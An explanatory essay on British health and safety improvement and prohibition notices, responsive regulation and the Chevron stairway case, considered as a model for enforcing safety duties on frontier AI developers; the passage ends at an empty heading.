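# Improvement and prohibition notices as a way to enforce AI safety duties

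## Safety duties, inspectors' notices and the enforcement pyramid

In Great Britain, an inspector who finds a business breaking workplace safety law can act without going to court. An improvement notice requires the business to fix the failure by a set date. A prohibition notice requires it to stop a dangerous activity until the danger is gone. A business that ignores either notice commits a crime. Parliament created both notices in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, and lawmakers in several countries are now considering similar powers over advanced artificial intelligence. Whether such an order could correct or halt an AI system depends partly on why Britain gave inspectors these powers, and on a theory about when regulators should use force.

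### General duties and the Robens report

A general duty is a legal duty to reach a standard of safety that doesn't list the measures required. Section 2 of the 1974 Act obliges every employer to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees. Section 3 extends protection to others the work may endanger, including the public, and section 6 puts duties on those who make articles and substances for use at work. A person or company that owes such a duty is called a duty-holder.

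The words "reasonably practicable" have a settled meaning. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an unsupported underground roadway gave way, the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The duty-holder may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. For example, an employer must fit a £500 guard to a saw that would otherwise cut off somebody's finger every few years. Under section 40 of the Act, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

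This way of writing safety law came from a committee that Barbara Castle, the minister for employment, appointed in May 1970 under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board. About 1,000 people a year were then dying at work. David Ashton (2022), a former safety inspector, recounts in *Why Robens?* that the committee found nine main groups of safety statutes with nearly 500 sets of regulations beneath them. A new regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one had taken fifteen. Only one in six of the accidents that employers reported under the Factories Act involved a breach of a specific regulation. Industry was also inventing materials and processes faster than civil servants could write rules about them. A general duty avoids this problem because it applies to a new machine as soon as the machine arrives.

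A duty to do what is reasonably practicable does not specify which guard a factory manager must fit, so somebody has to decide what the duty requires in that factory. The Robens committee did not want criminal courts to decide this, arguing that courts deal with events that have already happened, while prevention is a technical job. Prosecution also achieved little. In 1970, factory inspectors made 300,000 visits and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences, and the average fine was £40. Robens concluded that the long process from investigation to fine was "not a very effective way of producing an early remedy", as quoted in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing* (Payne, 2018), a lawyer's letter to an Australian parliamentary committee. The Robens committee therefore proposed that inspectors issue orders themselves, subject to appeal before a tribunal, and that they be able to stop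 work at once where danger was imminent. It wanted to keep prosecution for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences.

The Trades Union Congress disagreed, at first rejecting any replacement of specific requirements with a general duty of care. It pointed out that convictions for fire-safety offences had risen fivefold in 1969, after a disastrous fire in Glasgow, and asked why inspectors should wait for a disaster before prosecuting. W. H. Thompson, a solicitor who advised thousands of injured workers a year, thought the existing law failed because nobody enforced it. The £40 fine shows that weak penalties had little effect, but this is poor evidence about what heavy ones would have done. When an MP made the same complaint in the Commons, the Employment Secretary, Maurice Macmillan, answered that notices would let inspectors "secure more rapid improvements" (Hansard, 1973).

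He seems to have been right about speed. Before 1974 an inspector who wanted an order had to ask a court, and courts issued only a handful a year. Myers (2022), in *Unravelling the maze*, a review of how far Parliament and the regulator carried out the Robens proposals, reports that inspectors came to issue thousands of notices, that businesses appealed against few of them and that few appeals succeeded. Myers discloses that he is a former official of the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The review also describes the general duties as a translation into criminal law of the common-law duty of care, which courts had developed case by case.

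### Notices and civil suits

An improvement notice is an inspector's written order to fix a breach of safety law within a stated period. The business can normally keep operating while it does so.

A prohibition notice is an inspector's written order to stop an activity, immediately or from a stated date, until a stated danger has been remedied. It is based on the risk of serious injury, so an inspector can serve one even if nobody has yet broken a rule.

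The kind of civil suit that matters for AI is a court action by a public official, such as an American state attorney general. The official asks a judge for a money penalty or an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The defendant can continue the disputed conduct while the case runs unless the judge grants an early injunction.

An inspector's notice takes effect at once and leaves the business to appeal, whereas an official who sues must persuade a judge before anything changes. An inspector who has served a notice can still take other enforcement action. HSE's *Improvement and prohibition notices* warns inspectors that the facts behind a notice may also lead to a prosecution, and tells them to record their reasons.

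### The enforcement pyramid

An inspector who can advise, order changes, stop an activity or prosecute needs a way to choose between these options. The best-known theory of how to choose is responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They were responding to a long-running dispute over whether companies obey only when threatened or can be persuaded. They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion, then escalate or relent according to how the firm behaves.

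They drew the range of responses as a pyramid with persuasion at the base. The layers above it are, in order, a warning letter, a civil money penalty, criminal prosecution, the shutdown of a plant or suspension of a licence, and, at the tip, the permanent loss of the licence. The area of each layer shows its share of the regulator's activity, so most of it is at the bottom. A second pyramid, for whole industries, runs from self-regulation, through rules that firms write and the state ratifies and enforces, up to government rules with automatic punishment.

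British notices do not fit the pyramid neatly. An improvement notice belongs somewhere in the lower middle. A prohibition notice serves the same function as a plant shutdown, which Ayres and Braithwaite put above criminal prosecution, but an inspector can serve one on a first visit to a firm with a clean record.

The most obvious reason to start at the base of the pyramid is that persuasion costs less than punishment. A mining inspectorate that prefers punishment will, in Ayres and Braithwaite's phrase, spend "more time in court than in mines". Punishment also leads firms to look for loopholes and officials to write narrower rules to close them, until both lose sight of the hazard. Where technology changes quickly, the written rules will be out of date, so the regulator has to rely on persuasion for much of what it wants.

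The other reasons come from Braithwaite's fieldwork among company executives and in coal mines and nursing homes. He found that some managers agreed to expensive improvements even where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. They said they did so because it was the law or because it was right for the residents. Such managers take offence when an inspector treats them as crooks, and may stop trying. People also tell a friendly inspector more. Mine safety directors would take one aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point to the files that proved it.

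None of this works on a firm that cares only about money, so the upper layers of the pyramid matter for such firms. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls in the Second World War, estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and 75 per cent would obey as long as the threat to the 5 per cent was credible. This was only one administrator's impression, but it explains why a regulator that wants to be gentle with most firms must show that it can punish the few that try to evade the rules.

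A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever dare use it, and the station knows this. Regulators therefore need intermediate sanctions, each severe enough to matter and mild enough for the public to accept. Without them, firms gain by delaying, because they can bargain for easier terms while they put off the cost of complying. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that some, including the central bank and the broadcasting regulator, had enormous powers but almost never used them. Braithwaite and Grabosky could not measure whether those agencies got better results than the rest.

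The regulator should move back down the pyramid when the firm starts to comply. A firm that is still punished after it reforms has gained nothing by reforming. Ayres and Braithwaite add that forgiveness lets managers think of themselves as law-abiding people who slipped, and that repeatedly punishing a firm that now obeys the law damages the state's standing.

### A repeated game between regulator and firm

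The political scientist John Scholz made the formal argument for the theory in 1984 by modelling regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both do better if they cooperate than if both act selfishly. The firm wants low costs and the regulator wants compliance. The numbers below are illustrative, not Scholz's own. Each cell gives the firm's payoff and then the regulator's for a single visit.

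| | Regulator persuades | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm evades** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The 5 in the top right reflects the extra precautions that rigid enforcement gets from a firm that is already cooperating. The firm pays for all of them, including some that a sensible inspector would have waived.

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm should evade, because it scores 5 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0, depending on what the regulator does. The regulator should punish for the same reason. Each then scores 1, when both could have scored 3.

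Suppose that after each visit there is a 90 per cent chance of another, so that there are ten visits on average. The regulator can persuade every time, punish every time, or play tit-for-tat. Under tit-for-tat, it persuades on the first visit, then persuades if the firm complied last time and punishes if it did not. The firm knows the regulator's policy and chooses the response that serves it best.

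| Regulator's policy | Firm's best reply | Firm's expected total | Regulator's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always persuade | Always evade | 50 | 0 |
| Always punish | Always evade | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always comply | 30 | 30 |

A firm that always evades scores 5 on the first visit from a tit-for-tat regulator and 1 on each later visit, for an expected total of 14. A firm could instead evade, comply while it is being punished, and evade again once the regulator has forgiven it, for an expected total of about 26. A firm that always complies can expect 30, the highest of the three.

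The result depends on the chance of another visit, *w*. To the firm, always complying is worth 3/(1 − *w*), always evading is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), and alternating between the two is worth 5/(1 − *w*²). Complying is better than always evading when *w* is above one half, and better than alternating when *w* is above two thirds, which means an average of more than three visits. If *w* is below a quarter, the firm evades every time, and a regulator that starts with persuasion scores one point less than one that punishes from the start.

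Tit-for-tat easily beats constant leniency in this game. Its advantage over constant punishment is less secure, because it depends on the assumption that a punished firm gets 1 for evading and only 0 for complying. If the regulator had sanctions heavy enough to push that 1 below 0, a rational firm would comply under constant punishment too. The case for persuasion would then have to rest on factors missing from the table, such as court time, resentment and lost tip-offs. These may well be large, but the game does not show that they are.

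### Objections and replies

The game also assumes that the inspector sees every evasion. Suppose the inspector notices only half. From the second visit on, a firm that always evades averages 3, as much as an honest firm. It also got 5 on the first visit, so it does better by cheating. *Really Responsive Regulation*, by the legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black (2008), opens with a real example. Inspectors of sea fishing in England could check only a very small proportion of vessels and landings, and official auditors thought it impossible to determine how many breaches went undetected. Baldwin and Black complain that theories of enforcement cover how to treat an offender in much more detail than how to find one.

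They also argue that some risks are too grave for a regulator to start at the base of the pyramid. Under tit-for-tat, the regulator always lets the first evasion happen before it responds. In the table, it loses a few points this way and later wins them back. If the first evasion is an explosion that loses it 1,000 points, the game's expected ten visits, worth about 30 points in all, will not come near to making up for the loss.

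Defenders of the theory can accept this. They treat starting with persuasion as a default that allows exceptions, and Ayres and Braithwaite themselves say that no regulatory solution is universal. British law shows how to make the exception. The Robens committee wanted immediate prohibition for imminent danger, whatever the firm's attitude. An inspector who serves a prohibition notice is removing a hazard and need not be judging the firm's character, so the two can keep cooperating while the work is stopped. This answers the objection when an inspector can see the danger coming, but it helps less with a catastrophic but uncertain hazard, where experts disagree about whether the danger exists and nobody can confidently call it imminent.

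Firms also misread regulators' signals. When Baldwin and Black studied the enforcement of English law on illegal waste dumping, the environment department, local councils and the police shared the work. A firm contacted by all three may not know whose demands count, or whether a stern letter means that enforcement is escalating or just comes from a different office. A formal notice helps because it states who is ordering what and by when, but it cannot stop two agencies from making inconsistent demands. The people within a firm also differ in how they respond to a regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite see this as an advantage for the regulator, because an inspector can side with a firm's safety staff against its accountants.

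The pyramid also depends on repeated contact, and in some industries regulator and firm meet too seldom to escalate through its levels. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that a profit-seeking firm which expects a single encounter will cheat if the regulator opens with persuasion. They doubt that the state can afford to punish every such firm, except for the most serious offences. They also think that firms the regulator has never visited will learn from one well-publicised escalation. That is plausible in an industry with an active trade association, but much less so among itinerant fly-tippers.

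Baldwin and Black also doubt that firms respond to regulators as much as the theory supposes. Competition and industry habits often influence firms more, and giving advice first wastes time when the regulator already knows that a group of firms ignores it. Braithwaite later moved some way towards this view. He kept negotiation as the starting point but proposed that escalation depend on the kind of firm, with deterrence for calculating firms and loss of licence for incompetent or irrational ones. The regulator would then also have to tell these kinds of firm apart, which his own fieldwork suggests is hard. Regulators would treat a company as an unscrupulous profit-maker one month and as a responsible citizen the next, partly because they were dealing with a different person there.

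The legal scholar Karen Yeung objects that basing the regulator's response on a firm's attitude can be unfair, because a polite firm that has done great harm may be treated more leniently than a rude one that has done little. Guidelines can reduce this unfairness but leave the regulator somewhat less flexible. Regulators could also base the strongest orders on the size of the danger, as they do with prohibition notices, and consider cooperation only when deciding what happens afterwards.

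Moving back down the pyramid is harder than the diagram suggests, because a prosecution can sour the relationship on which persuasion depends. Many regulators also lack a full range of sanctions. Some can impose only trivial fines, while others have a sanction so severe, such as revoking a major utility's licence, that nobody believes they will use it. Ayres and Braithwaite identified this gap themselves, but their remedy of adding intermediate sanctions needs a legislature willing to create them. Studies of inspection have since tested parts of the theory in practice.

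### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. Statutes usually define it by the computing power used in training, and California's 2025 law sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. One argument for stopping a model by order is that a developer can serve it to millions of people, so a dangerous fault reaches all of them at once, while a civil suit may take years. Detailed rules also go out of date even faster for AI than they did for the factories of 1970. Few companies build frontier models, so a regulator would deal with each of them repeatedly, as tit-for-tat requires. But outsiders cannot easily see what a developer does with a model inside the company, and some of the harms people fear would leave no chance for a second round of enforcement. Authorities have already halted AI products by order. Italy's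 data protection regulator stopped ChatGPT in 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless taxis the same year, and in June 2026 an order applied to two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the American developer Anthropic.

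## How an improvement notice orders a failure to be put right

Most safety failures don't require work to stop, and British inspectors normally deal with these through an improvement notice. Section 21 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* sets out what the notice must contain.

### What section 21 requires

Before issuing an improvement notice, an inspector must form the opinion that someone is breaking safety law, or has broken it in circumstances that make it likely the breach will continue or be repeated. The inspector cannot issue a notice for a breach that is over and unlikely to recur, though it may still be grounds for prosecution. If a business appeals, the tribunal will expect the inspector to have made reasonable enquiries, and HSE warns its staff that the business may challenge the notice by pointing to facts the inspector could have discovered but didn't.

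The notice must then name the legal provision. An inspector can get this wrong even when the workplace is unsafe. In *Chilcott v Thermal Transfer Ltd*, the inspector faulted a company for having no method statement (a written plan for doing a job safely). The company had one. If it failed at all, it failed to supervise the work so that people followed the plan, and the court would not uphold a notice that identified the wrong failure.

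The notice then gives the inspector's reasons. HSE tells inspectors that repeating the words of the law doesn't count as giving a reason. The recipient must "fairly know" what it has done wrong and what it has to do to put that right.

The notice must also require the recipient to remedy the breach or "the matters occasioning it", so an inspector can address the cause of a breach as well as the breach itself. HSE's *Types of notice*, a guide for inspectors, adds that the business must be able to finish the remedy within the period set by the notice. This restriction matters a good deal for risks that never go away. An inspector can order a factory to fit a guard to a machine by 1 June, but an order to keep the guard in good condition would be invalid because the factory could never finish complying with it. The inspector can instead give the factory until 1 June to set up a suitable system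 for maintaining its guards. The notice should not demand more than the law does. Inspectors who want to recommend something better can do so in a covering letter, which has no legal force.

Finally, the notice must state a period for compliance. Under the Act, this period may not end before the time for appealing runs out, so it must be at least 21 days. The inspector can allow longer, but HSE's *Drafting notices* recommends the shortest realistic period, taking account of delivery times for new equipment and whether the business already knew about the breach. Inspectors normally discuss the date with the business before serving the notice.

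### Directions, extensions and withdrawal

Section 23 of the Act allows but does not require the inspector to add directions on how to comply. The directions may refer to an approved code of practice, which is the regulator's practical guidance on meeting a legal duty, and may offer a choice of remedies. The inspector cannot direct work on a building that is more onerous than current building regulations would require for a new one, unless the safety law in question is stricter.

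In practice HSE wants nearly every improvement notice to include directions in an attached schedule. It also wants the schedule to allow "any other equally effective measures", a phrase its lawyers have agreed. A company ordered to fit a guard could therefore redesign the machine instead, so that nobody needs to reach into it. Under HSE's *Conditions for a valid notice*, the company should be able to tell when it has reached the required standard, without waiting for an inspector's approval.

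Each notice covers one requirement. If a factory has an unguarded saw and no system for making sure people use guards, the inspector should serve two notices, which can have different deadlines.

An inspector can withdraw an improvement notice at any time before its deadline, for example because new information has made it inappropriate. The inspector can also extend the deadline, even after it has passed, provided no appeal is pending. HSE discourages late extensions, and says that a business that misses the deadline without having asked for more time should ordinarily be considered for prosecution. It advises inspectors to visit shortly before the deadline, while there is still time to extend it, and to return with a colleague immediately after it to collect evidence if the work isn't done.

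### Appeals and the offence of ignoring a notice

The recipient can appeal to an employment tribunal, which may cancel the notice, affirm it or affirm it with changes. Under section 24 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal decides the appeal or the recipient withdraws it. A prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal directs otherwise.

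Suppose an inspector serves an improvement notice on 1 March, with compliance due by 30 April. The company has 21 days to appeal, counting the day of service, so it must appeal by 21 March. If it appeals on 20 March and the tribunal hears the case in September, the company does not have to comply with the notice in the meantime. The tribunal can then uphold the notice and set a new compliance date. If the company instead withdraws its appeal in September, it may be in breach at once, because the 30 April deadline has passed. HSE's *Notice of appeal* advises inspectors to point this out to the tribunal.

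The suspension protects a business from spending money on a remedy that the tribunal may later find the law never required. It also leaves the hazard in place during the appeal. A building job may finish before the appeal does, and HSE accepts that an improvement notice can be ineffective against such short-lived work. If there is no risk of serious injury, the inspector can't serve a prohibition notice, and can only remind the business that continued non-compliance will count against it at sentencing in any later prosecution. The same problem would arise if a developer trained or tested an AI model for only a few weeks.

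Once a notice is in force, failing to comply with it is an offence under section 33 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. The maximum penalty in the higher criminal courts is two years' imprisonment, an unlimited fine, or both. HSE does not rush to prosecute. WorkNest, a consultancy that advises employers, describes a company that received four improvement notices and still had not complied with two of them months after the deadline, despite three extensions. The court convicted both the company and its director. The Crown is exempt, and its departments instead receive similar-looking notices that have no legal force.

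### The West Dorset stress notice

This procedure works well for guards and scaffolds, because anyone can see whether they are there. Work-related stress is a harder case. HSE served the first improvement notice about it in the summer of 2003, on West Dorset General Hospitals NHS Trust, a public body running hospitals in the south of England.

The trust held three stars, the best rating in the health service, but a former employee had complained to HSE about stress. *Stressful crimes* (Goldman and Lewis, 2003) adds that 28 speech therapists complained formally about staff shortages at about the same time. Soon afterwards 57 clerical workers complained that they were working up to 12 hours a day to clear a backlog. According to the trade magazine Personnel Today, HSE inspected in July and found that the trust had no stress policy and had not assessed the risk of stress to its staff.

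The inspector, Alastair Cannon, planned the notice months before it was served. The documents that HSE (2005) later released include an email of 22 April 2003 in which he told colleagues that he intended to serve it, and a letter of 9 July to the trust's chief executive. The exact date of service is unclear. HSE's list describes an email of 11 September as an update on plans to issue the notice, but Public Finance's *NHS trust in trouble over staff stress* (2003) had already reported that it was served in early August, with a deadline of 15 December.

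Accounts of the wording also conflict. Goldman and Lewis wrote that the notice required the trust to reduce stress levels. Paddon, in *Stressed out*, wrote that it required a "suitable and sufficient" assessment by a specified date, and Brightmine's *Legal Q & A* also describes an order to carry out a risk assessment. Public Finance reported that the trust had to survey its staff and develop policies and plans to address the findings. An order to assess and plan is much more likely, because it matches the breach that the inspector found and the trust could finish the work by December. Keeping stress down is an open-ended task, which HSE tells inspectors to leave out.

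The trust was already under two legal duties when the inspector arrived. The table shows what the notice added to them.

| Source of the duty | What the trust had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2 of the 1974 Act | Ensure employees' health, so far as is reasonably practicable | None |
| Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 | Assess risks to employees and decide how to control them | None |
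| Improvement notice | Assess the risk from work-related stress and plan how to deal with it | 15 December 2003 |

Section 2 covers health in general. The 1999 regulations required employers to assess risks, and Paddon counted pressures at work that could cause high and long-lasting stress among them. The trust had not assessed those pressures, and neither section 2 nor the regulations set a date for doing so. After the notice, the trust knew which risk it had to assess and by when, and its managers knew that missing the date was a crime.

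The trust did not contest the notice. Personnel Today reported that its human resources director welcomed the intervention and planned to use HSE's draft standards on managing stress. A survey across the trust collected nearly 400,000 pieces of data, and researchers at Exeter University drew up an action plan before they had finished analysing the results. The lowest response came from the trust's 1,250 nurses, who, according to their union, could not find time for the 20-minute questionnaire. Personnel Today reported that by early 2004 HSE had extended the trust's deadline by three months, to 15 March.

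Occupational Health, a sister title of Personnel Today, later wrote that the notice had led to "a rapid improvement in stress management", in an article about the second such notice, served on United Lincolnshire Hospitals NHS Trust. This was a journalist's judgement of how the West Dorset trust managed the risk, and it doesn't show whether anybody there became less stressed. An employer can assess the risk and write a plan without shortening the working day. An order to assess the risks of an AI model could likewise produce a thorough document without making the model any safer.

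Inspectors can reduce this problem by checking whether the system works. HSE more recently examined a firm that other employers paid to check their workers for asthma, dermatitis and hearing loss. The checks were so poor that early signs of disease could have gone unnoticed. Assurity Consulting's *HSE takes landmark enforcement action against occupational health service provider* reports that HSE first stopped the activity with a prohibition notice. It then served an improvement notice after finding that the firm had no competent medical oversight, no quality assurance and no clear procedure for passing on bad results. Like West Dorset's, these are failures of management, but they concern how the system works in practice as well as whether the paperwork exists.

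### Does the inspector write the rule after the event?

The general duty doesn't mention stress policies, and until 2003 HSE had never ordered an employer to deal with stress. Its own standards were still drafts, due for full introduction in 2004. A critic could say that the inspector made up a rule and applied it retroactively to West Dorset. Personnel Today's *HSE stress initiative may do more harm than good* (2003) warned that HSE's approach could confuse employers and intrude on employees' private lives. Stress is also an awkward subject for a legal standard because, as Goldman and Lewis remark, work that stimulates one person will make another ill.

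The critic is right that the notice gave the duty a meaning nobody had enforced before. But Goldman and Lewis point out that employers had been under a duty to assess risks for more than ten years, so West Dorset could only have been surprised by which risks counted. The notice also imposed no penalty for the years without a stress policy. The trust would commit the offence of defying it only if it failed to act after receiving written reasons and several months' warning. If the trust had thought the inspector was wrong about the law, it could have appealed and done nothing until the tribunal ruled.

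If inspectors don't settle what a general duty means, courts will, but only after the event, as the Robens committee complained. A business that dislikes uncertainty should prefer to learn what the duty requires while it still has time to comply.

This defence depends on the notice being clear about the remedy, but an inspector may not be able to tell easily which reasonably practicable steps a business has missed. If the facts still show that something must improve, HSE advises that the existence of a risk should be enough to uphold the notice. On appeal, the inspector must show that the notice was properly served, but the business must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. This is tolerable for a factory, because the owner usually understands the machinery better than the inspector and can look up what similar factories do. It would be harsher in a field where nobody yet agrees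 on which precautions work.

A notice also binds only its recipient. A hospital in the next county with no stress policy was under the same general duty as West Dorset but had no deadline. HSE publishes notices in a public register, where other employers can learn what inspectors expect. But publication can hurt a business, and HSE notes that some recipients continue an appeal after complying in order to challenge the public record.

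## How a prohibition notice stops work, and how Chevron overturned one

An appeal suspends an improvement notice, often for months, while the hazard stays in place. An inspector who thinks somebody could soon die can instead use a faster order, the prohibition notice, under section 22 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*.

### What section 22 requires

To issue a prohibition notice, an inspector only needs to believe that an activity involves, or will involve, "a risk of serious personal injury". The business need not have broken the law, so an inspector can stop work they consider dangerous enough to cause such an injury even in a factory that has followed every regulation. The power also covers work that a business is likely to do, so an inspector can prohibit the use of a crane before anyone has switched it on.

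The notice must state the inspector's opinion and specify the matters that create the risk. If the inspector believes that any of those matters also breaks safety law, the notice must name the legal provision and give reasons. The notice must also direct the recipient not to carry on the activity until those matters are remedied. The business can therefore restart once it has removed the danger, and section 22 doesn't require it to get the inspector's permission first. But if it restarts after an inadequate repair, it breaches the notice.

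The direction can take effect immediately or at the end of a stated period. A delay makes sense where a sudden stop would be dangerous, for example in a furnace that has to cool slowly. Most notices are immediate, according to *Served with a prohibition notice*, a guide by the law firm Gateley. The Robens committee had proposed immediate prohibition for imminent danger, but the section as amended in 1987 doesn't mention imminence. An inspector can therefore stop work immediately because of an injury that might take years to develop. HSE's *Businesses ordered to stop work with engineered stone after failing safety inspections* describes a recent example. Cutting engineered stone dry typically exposes workers to five to ten times as much silica dust as cutting it wet, and the lung disease this dust causes usually takes years to appear.

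Breaching a prohibition notice is the same crime as breaching an improvement notice, with the same maximum penalty. The time limit for appealing is also the same, but the ban continues during the appeal unless the business asks for a suspension and the tribunal agrees. Suppose an inspector serves an immediate notice on a quarry on 1 March. The quarry appeals on 3 March, and the tribunal suspends the notice from 20 March. If the quarry did any of the prohibited work between 1 and 20 March, it committed a crime, even if the tribunal cancels the notice in the autumn.

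HSE waits five weeks after serving a notice before adding it to its public register, partly to allow for an appeal. An entry stays there for five years, according to *HSE appeals* (Gunnyeon, 2018), a briefing for Scottish solicitors. Customers may read the entry before they award a contract.

### A notice against a service

Section 22 applies to activities, whether or not they involve a machine. In July 2026 HSE announced its first prohibition notice against an occupational health provider, the firm that later received an improvement notice for its lack of medical oversight. HSE found that the firm used inadequately trained, unqualified and unsupervised staff to check the health of workers exposed to wood dust and noise.

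The firm endangered workers by giving unreliable results, though it did not make the dust or the noise itself. An employer who is wrongly told that everyone is healthy has no reason to change anything, so a worker with early asthma goes on breathing the dust until the damage is permanent. HSE decided that this was a risk of serious personal injury and stopped the checks. The checks lead to injury less directly than an unguarded saw does, because the injury happens on somebody else's premises and depends on what the employer does with the results. An AI model that gave people unreliable medical advice would endanger them in much the same way.

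### The corroded stairways

Inspectors who act on an opinion will sometimes be wrong. The leading case on such a mistake concerns Chevron North Sea Ltd, which operated an oil production vessel in the Captain Field in the North Sea. People reached the vessel mainly by helicopter and might need the stairways to the helideck to escape in an emergency.

On 23 April 2013 an HSE inspector, Mr Conner, arrived with three specialist colleagues for a planned inspection. Scottish Legal News' *HM Inspector of Health & Safety loses appeal against tribunal’s decision* reports that they found what seemed to be heavy corrosion on the treads of all three stairways and on the steel grating around the helideck. To find out how much sound metal lay under the rust, an inspector hit the steel with a fire axe instead of the usual hammer, and the axe went through. Mr Conner concluded that the steel would not hold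 a group of men evacuating with their equipment, perhaps at a run, and he served a prohibition notice on the use of the stairways and grating.

Chevron had already started work on one stairway. The installation's manager promised to have the rest done straight away and to keep everyone off the stairs until then. By the time the inspectors left on 25 April, the crew had finished all the work except that on the forward stairway, which was for evacuation.

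Chevron appealed in May. In July it arranged to have the metalwork taken off the vessel for testing, and a laboratory tested it in November. The expert's report, dated March 2014, found that all the metal met the British Standard for strength except the panel that the axe had damaged. That panel might well have passed too, but the damage made it impossible to tell.

HSE objected to this evidence, arguing that the tribunal should consider only what the inspector knew, or ought to have known, when he served the notice. The tribunal heard the case in Aberdeen in September 2014 and dealt with the objection by deciding the appeal twice.

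The tribunal first considered the case without the laboratory report. It found that serving the notice on 23 April had been "unnecessary and unreasonable", because nobody was using the stairs and repairs were under way. The inspector could have waited until he was about to leave, when he would have seen that work on the forward stairway had not begun. Without the report, the tribunal would have kept the notice for that stairway only. It then took the report into account, found that there had been no risk of serious injury on the day, and cancelled the whole notice in March 2015.

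HSE appealed to the Inner House of the Court of Session, Scotland's civil appeal court, which upheld both of the tribunal's findings in April 2016. The finding that did not rely on the report means that a company's own precautions can make a notice unnecessary. English judges seem to have been less receptive to this idea. Sackville Hamilton and Whitaker (2015), two solicitors who summarised the *Rotary Yorkshire* case, report that an inspector who has concluded that there is a serious risk need not ask the contractor to fix it first. The difference would matter to an AI developer that offered to pause a model in the hope of avoiding an order.

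### Two meanings of risk

*Rotary Yorkshire* also conflicted with the Scottish decision on later evidence. An employment tribunal had upheld a prohibition notice against Rotary Yorkshire Ltd, but the High Court cancelled it on appeal (Collins, 2014, *Rotary Yorkshire Ltd v Hague (HM's Health & Safety Inspectors)*; Appleby, 2014, *Enforcement notices*). HSE took the case to the Court of Appeal, which sided with the inspector in June 2015. Lord Justice Laws held that the tribunal should ask only whether the facts that the inspector knew, or ought to have known, justified the notice. He reasoned that an inspector may be dealing with an emergency and may have a duty to act on a danger that later turns out not to exist. Cancelling the notice, in his view, would seem to criticise the inspector for doing that duty.

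Lord Carloway, who gave the leading opinion in the Inner House, thought this defeated the purpose of an appeal on the facts. A company could prove that the inspector had been wrong about the steel and still lose. For nearly two years, tribunals in England and Scotland had to apply the same section of the Act differently.

The two courts used the word "risk" differently. Suppose that corrosion that looks a certain way hides dangerously weak steel in one case out of five. An inspector who sees it should serve a notice to keep people off, because a one-in-five chance of a fall is far too high. In the other four cases, a laboratory would later find that the steel was sound. The English approach would uphold all five notices because the evidence justified each one at the time, while the Scottish approach would have the tribunal cancel four of them, even though the inspector was right to serve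 them all.

| What the inspector could have known | What later tests find | Result in *Rotary Yorkshire* terms | Result in *Chevron* terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to justify the notice | The danger was real | Notice stands | Notice stands |
| Enough to justify the notice | There was no danger | Notice stands | Tribunal cancels or modifies it |
| Too little to justify the notice | The danger was real | Tribunal cancels or modifies it | Notice probably stands |

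The Scottish approach could therefore help an inspector who acted on a hunch that turned out to be correct, though the courts did not have to decide this in Chevron's case. It also makes the number of notices tribunals cancel a poor measure of inspectors' judgment. Where the evidence of danger is uncertain, as it often is for AI, tribunals might cancel many notices that inspectors were right to serve.

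### The Supreme Court's ruling

HSE appealed again, and in February 2018 the UK Supreme Court unanimously preferred the Scottish approach. Lady Black (2018), in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited*, accepted that the wording of section 24, which governs appeals, didn't settle the question, and she looked at how the notice system works as a whole.

Lady Black reasoned that the decision to serve a notice depends on the inspector's opinion, and that the inspector often has to decide urgently and "without the luxury of comprehensive information". An appeal, however, is against the notice, not the inspector's opinion. Both sides agreed that the tribunal had to form its own view of the facts, with due regard to the inspector's expertise, and she saw no good reason to keep relevant evidence from it. If the evidence shows that there was no risk, the tribunal should cancel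 or modify the notice, even if the inspector was fully justified in serving it.

The tribunal must still judge the risk as it was on the day the inspector served the notice. It can therefore consider a November test that shows how strong the steel was in April, but not a new stairway that the company fitted in May. Similarly, a tribunal reviewing an order against an AI model would have to separate new tests of the version the inspector stopped from tests of a version the developer had since corrected.

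HSE feared that admitting later evidence would weaken its inspectors. Smith (2018), in *Enforcement Notice Appeals post-Chevron*, adds that HSE relied on the Robens report as evidence of what Parliament had intended, and that the justices found the report no help. Smith was one of Chevron's barristers, so his account of the hearing comes from the winning side. Lady Black thought inspectors might feel freer to act if they knew an appeal could correct a mistake. The notice would still protect people from the moment it was served, because a breach committed before a tribunal cancels the notice remains a crime. She gave no evidence about how inspectors behave, but her argument is persuasive, because an inspector who knows that a tribunal may cancel a notice without blaming anyone has little reason to hold back.

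HSE also argued that prohibition notices encourage employers to keep good safety systems, so that they can show an inspector on the spot that the work is safe. Employers might not bother to keep such systems if they could prove this two years later instead. Lady Black answered that a notice stays in force during the appeal, and that the disruption gives employers enough reason to avoid getting one.

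She probably worried too little about delay. HSE had warned that expert evidence would make appeals slower and more expensive, and she replied that the tribunal controls the timetable and that a business under a ban will want to move quickly. Chevron's appeal took 22 months to decide. Chevron may have felt little urgency because its crew had finished most of the work within two days, but collecting and testing the metal took most of a year. Gunnyeon now advises companies to consider getting expert evidence when they receive a notice, which is likely to make such appeals more common.

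### Who pays for a mistaken halt

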